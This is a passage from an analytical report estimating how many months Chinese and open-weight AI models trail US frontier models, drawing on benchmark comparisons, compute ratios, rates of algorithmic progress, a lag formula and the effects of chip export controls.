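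People who want to keep their test questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, warns that faulty hosting could exaggerate the gap. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. Its estimate of eight months is therefore probably closer to the real lag in general ability than Epoch's estimate of four.

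An average can also hide very uneven skills. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 97.1 percent. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Open models were also about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

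Distillation would produce this kind of unevenness, because a student model improves most on tasks for which it has the teacher's answers. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. Yet in the 32-step network attack, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) recorded an average of 17 steps for K3 and 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. American developers block many hacking requests, so a distiller would collect few good examples. The scores alone can't establish this, because a developer that concentrated on ordinary programming would get the same pattern.

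Some leading models are missing from these comparisons because Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and closed developers hold back some of their best ones for safety or commercial reasons. If a leader kept each model for three months before selling it and followers released theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months would mean a real lag of seven.

For someone planning a cyberattack, however, the gap may be smaller than CAISI measured, because it tested the American models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The public versions refuse many hacking requests, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks.

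None of these tests measures how many people a developer can serve. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips, and a few machines are enough to produce a benchmark score, but serving millions of users takes many copies of the model running at once. Kumar and Sahu argue in *From Chips to LLMs* that China is most constrained in serving users at this scale. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, such as V4 Pro, has to be spread over many chips, which can spend up to half their time exchanging data. Chinese clusters have slower connections than Nvidia's, so they gain less useful output from each added chip. A follower six months behind in capability could therefore be years behind in how many people it can serve.

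### The newest comparisons

Since September, measurements have disagreed even on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models trailed US models by 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4.

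A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In June the gap had been half as large, with Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2 at 51 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, partly by adding one on which Chinese models do worse, so some of the increase comes from the new tests.

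A gap in benchmark points also doesn't convert directly into months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every generation of models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models of a particular era. Good models all score near the top of an old test, which makes followers look close, while a new and difficult test can show large gaps between the same models.

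Rankings are even less stable. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Followers look closest to the leaders just after releasing a model and just before the leaders release theirs.

Tom's Hardware predicts that the lag could grow to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla estimated in September. It does not explain the nine-month figure. The gap may well have widened in the autumn, but the remote access rule can't have been the reason. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was on the index eight days later, so Moonshot must have done most of the model's training before the rule applied.

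### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

A follower's prospects depend on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. Published estimates of this rate differ enormously.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict the next word of a text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the yearly fall at about sixfold, with a range of 1- to 50-fold. That same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated it at 16- to 60-fold for what it calls catch-up progress.

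How long denial delays a follower depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. In the earlier worked example, a follower stuck at a tenth of the leader's compute needed about 25 months to reach the leader's level with threefold progress a year. It would need 15 months at sixfold, 10 at sixteenfold, and less than 7 at sixtyfold.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Word prediction reflects pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which produced most of the progress after 2023. DeepSeek's models illustrate how much post-training can add. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek's score rose from 133 to 146 between December 2024 and December 2025, while the compute behind its models grew by only 27 percent.

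Epoch's range is also wide because it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of growing compute. The estimate depends heavily on how much of the gain compute would have produced alone. Suppose scores rise 15 points a year while compute quadruples. If each tenfold increase in compute is worth 10 points, compute explains 6 of the 15, and the other 9 correspond to an eightfold improvement in algorithms. If a tenfold increase is worth 15 points, the estimated improvement is 2.5-fold, and if it is worth 7.5 points, 25-fold.

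Catch-up estimates are higher because they count everything that lets a later developer reach an earlier level of capability with less compute, including distillation, better data, and the knowledge that the goal is achievable. The estimates also depend on which models one compares. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute 21 months later, a rate of just under threefold a year. But DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute after only three months, which would imply a rate of several thousandfold a year. The second comparison mostly reflects a difference between two companies at about the same time rather than a sustainable trend.

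MIRI's range is therefore better for estimating how soon a capability will spread once someone has demonstrated it, while the lower estimates are better for judging how quickly the whole field, including its leader, advances.

### Why greater efficiency also helps the leader

Cheaper training does not necessarily close the gap. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of capability, from a performance effect, in which every developer gets more capability for the same spending. In their example, the developer with the largest budget reaches a new capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it after further efficiency gains, but by then the first developer has moved well beyond it.

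The performance effect keeps the follower behind as long as extra effective compute still adds useful capability and the leader gets new methods at least as early as the follower. A method that doubles both developers' efficiency leaves the ratio of their effective compute unchanged. If a method works best in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, the leader gains more from it than the follower.

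The gap closes when customers have little use for more capability. If two models both summarise a contract correctly, a further gain in efficiency lets the follower's customers pay less but gives the leader's customers nothing new. A follower can also catch up if it discovers methods and keeps them secret, or if the leader lacks the money or chips to apply a new method on a larger scale.

For dangerous capabilities, the access effect matters even if the gap never closes. A model that can break into hospital networks is dangerous in a criminal's hands even if better models exist. The leader's advantage in such cases is time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

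### The lag formula with measured values

The lag formula in the report's first section requires growth rates for compute and algorithms, a compute ratio, and the time algorithms take to spread. We can use growth of 3-fold or 6-fold a year for algorithms and McGuire's estimate of 4.2-fold a year for compute.

The compute ratio is harder to choose. ChinaTalk's count implies that the rest of the world has about six times as much AI compute as Chinese companies, but comparing individual models gives higher ratios. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 14 times as much compute for GPT-5 in August 2025 as Alibaba had used a month earlier for Qwen3-235B, its best open model. xAI's Grok 4, also from July 2025, took about 104 times as much as the Qwen model. Epoch marks both American figures as speculative. The table gives the lag in months that the formula predicts.

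| Compute ratio | Algorithms 3× a year, spreading at once | 3× a year, after six months | 6× a year, spreading at once | 6× a year, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| 14 | 12 | 15 | 10 | 13 |
| 104 | 22 | 25 | 17 | 21 |

Raising the ratio from 6 to 14 adds three or four months to the follower's lag. If new algorithms take six months to reach the follower, the lag grows by about as much, and by more when algorithms improve faster. Rapid progress therefore makes secrecy more valuable to the leader, although it also helps a follower that learns new methods immediately.

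Nearly all the predictions are longer than the measured four to eight months. The prediction in the last row is the least accurate. The formula puts Alibaba about two years behind xAI, but Grok 4 scored less than two ECI points above Qwen3-235B. Either the compute estimate for Grok 4 is badly wrong or xAI got little benefit from much of that compute.

The formula predicts a lag of 12 months with a ratio of 14, threefold algorithmic progress and no delay. To be only four to eight months behind, Chinese developers would have to reach the same results using a sixth to two fifths of the compute that the leader's methods require. This is plausible, because Mertens and colleagues found much larger differences in efficiency between developers of smaller models. The saving could come from distillation or better engineering, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

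Part of the difference may come from the tests. If the true lag is the eight to ten months that Ihle measured on private benchmarks, Chinese developers need only have used about 40 to 60 percent of the compute the formula predicts for training.

The formula gives the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, whereas Epoch, CAISI and AISI measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's level. The two are equal when both sides advance steadily, but after a sudden jump by the leader, catching up can take much longer than the measured lag. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them.

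Unequal growth makes the difference harder to explain. If a follower's compute grew by 27 percent a year, as DeepSeek's did in 2025, a ratio of 14 would imply a lag of about two years. DeepSeek did not fall that far behind, so it must have found large savings elsewhere. It also moved to a much bigger model with V4, and may not have been able to postpone that move for long.

With MIRI's catch-up rates instead, the formula gives a lag of about six to eight months for a ratio of 14, close to the measurements. This match is only weak confirmation, because MIRI's rates already include the benefit of copying the leader, whereas the formula applies the same rate of progress to both sides.

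### How much delay the controls caused

Chinese developers might have been behind even without chip controls, so a measured lag is not a measure of the delay the controls caused. Kumar and Sahu ask whether the controls have kept China from catching up, but give no figure in months. They conclude that the answer depends on the goal, because the gap in chips has widened while the gap in models has narrowed.

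The closest published figures do not isolate how much the controls lengthen the lag. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is a forecast of the whole gap, whatever its causes. Moonshot's insiders predicted a longer interval between releases, not a longer lag, if the company lost its overseas compute. Kumar and Sahu cite a Stanford report in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from over 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 percent in March 2026. The gap might have closed sooner without the controls, although critics can use the narrowing as evidence that the controls failed.

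The formula can at least suggest an order of magnitude. Chinese companies now hold about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, which makes the ratio 6. If they held a quarter, close to China's former share of Nvidia's revenue, the ratio would be 3. With threefold algorithmic progress, the controls would then account for a little over three months of lag. If they held half, the controls would account for between eight and nine months. These figures leave out the extra experiments that Chinese researchers could have run, so the real effect could be larger.

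They also rest on a guess about what China would have bought without American controls. Chinese companies might have spent far more on chips after ChatGPT's success, or Beijing might have steered them to Huawei anyway. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them. It is unclear whether the lack of sales was due to American controls, Beijing's policy, or Beijing's reaction to the controls.

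Chinese developers' response further complicates any estimate. Kumar and Sahu argue that the compute shortage pushed these developers towards more efficient designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each request. If so, the controls withheld compute but also encouraged methods that need less of it, and the measured lag reflects only the net effect. Some of those methods might have appeared anyway, because efficient models are also cheaper to sell.

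Britain, Germany and Japan are poor comparisons for China, because they could buy chips freely but lacked its researchers and spending on training. For years, the controls were loose enough that Chinese companies could stockpile, rent or smuggle the chips they needed. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on Nvidia H800s that it had acquired before the rules tightened. The models released up to November 2026 therefore show the effect of loose controls on companies that had time to prepare, and stricter controls could cause a longer delay.
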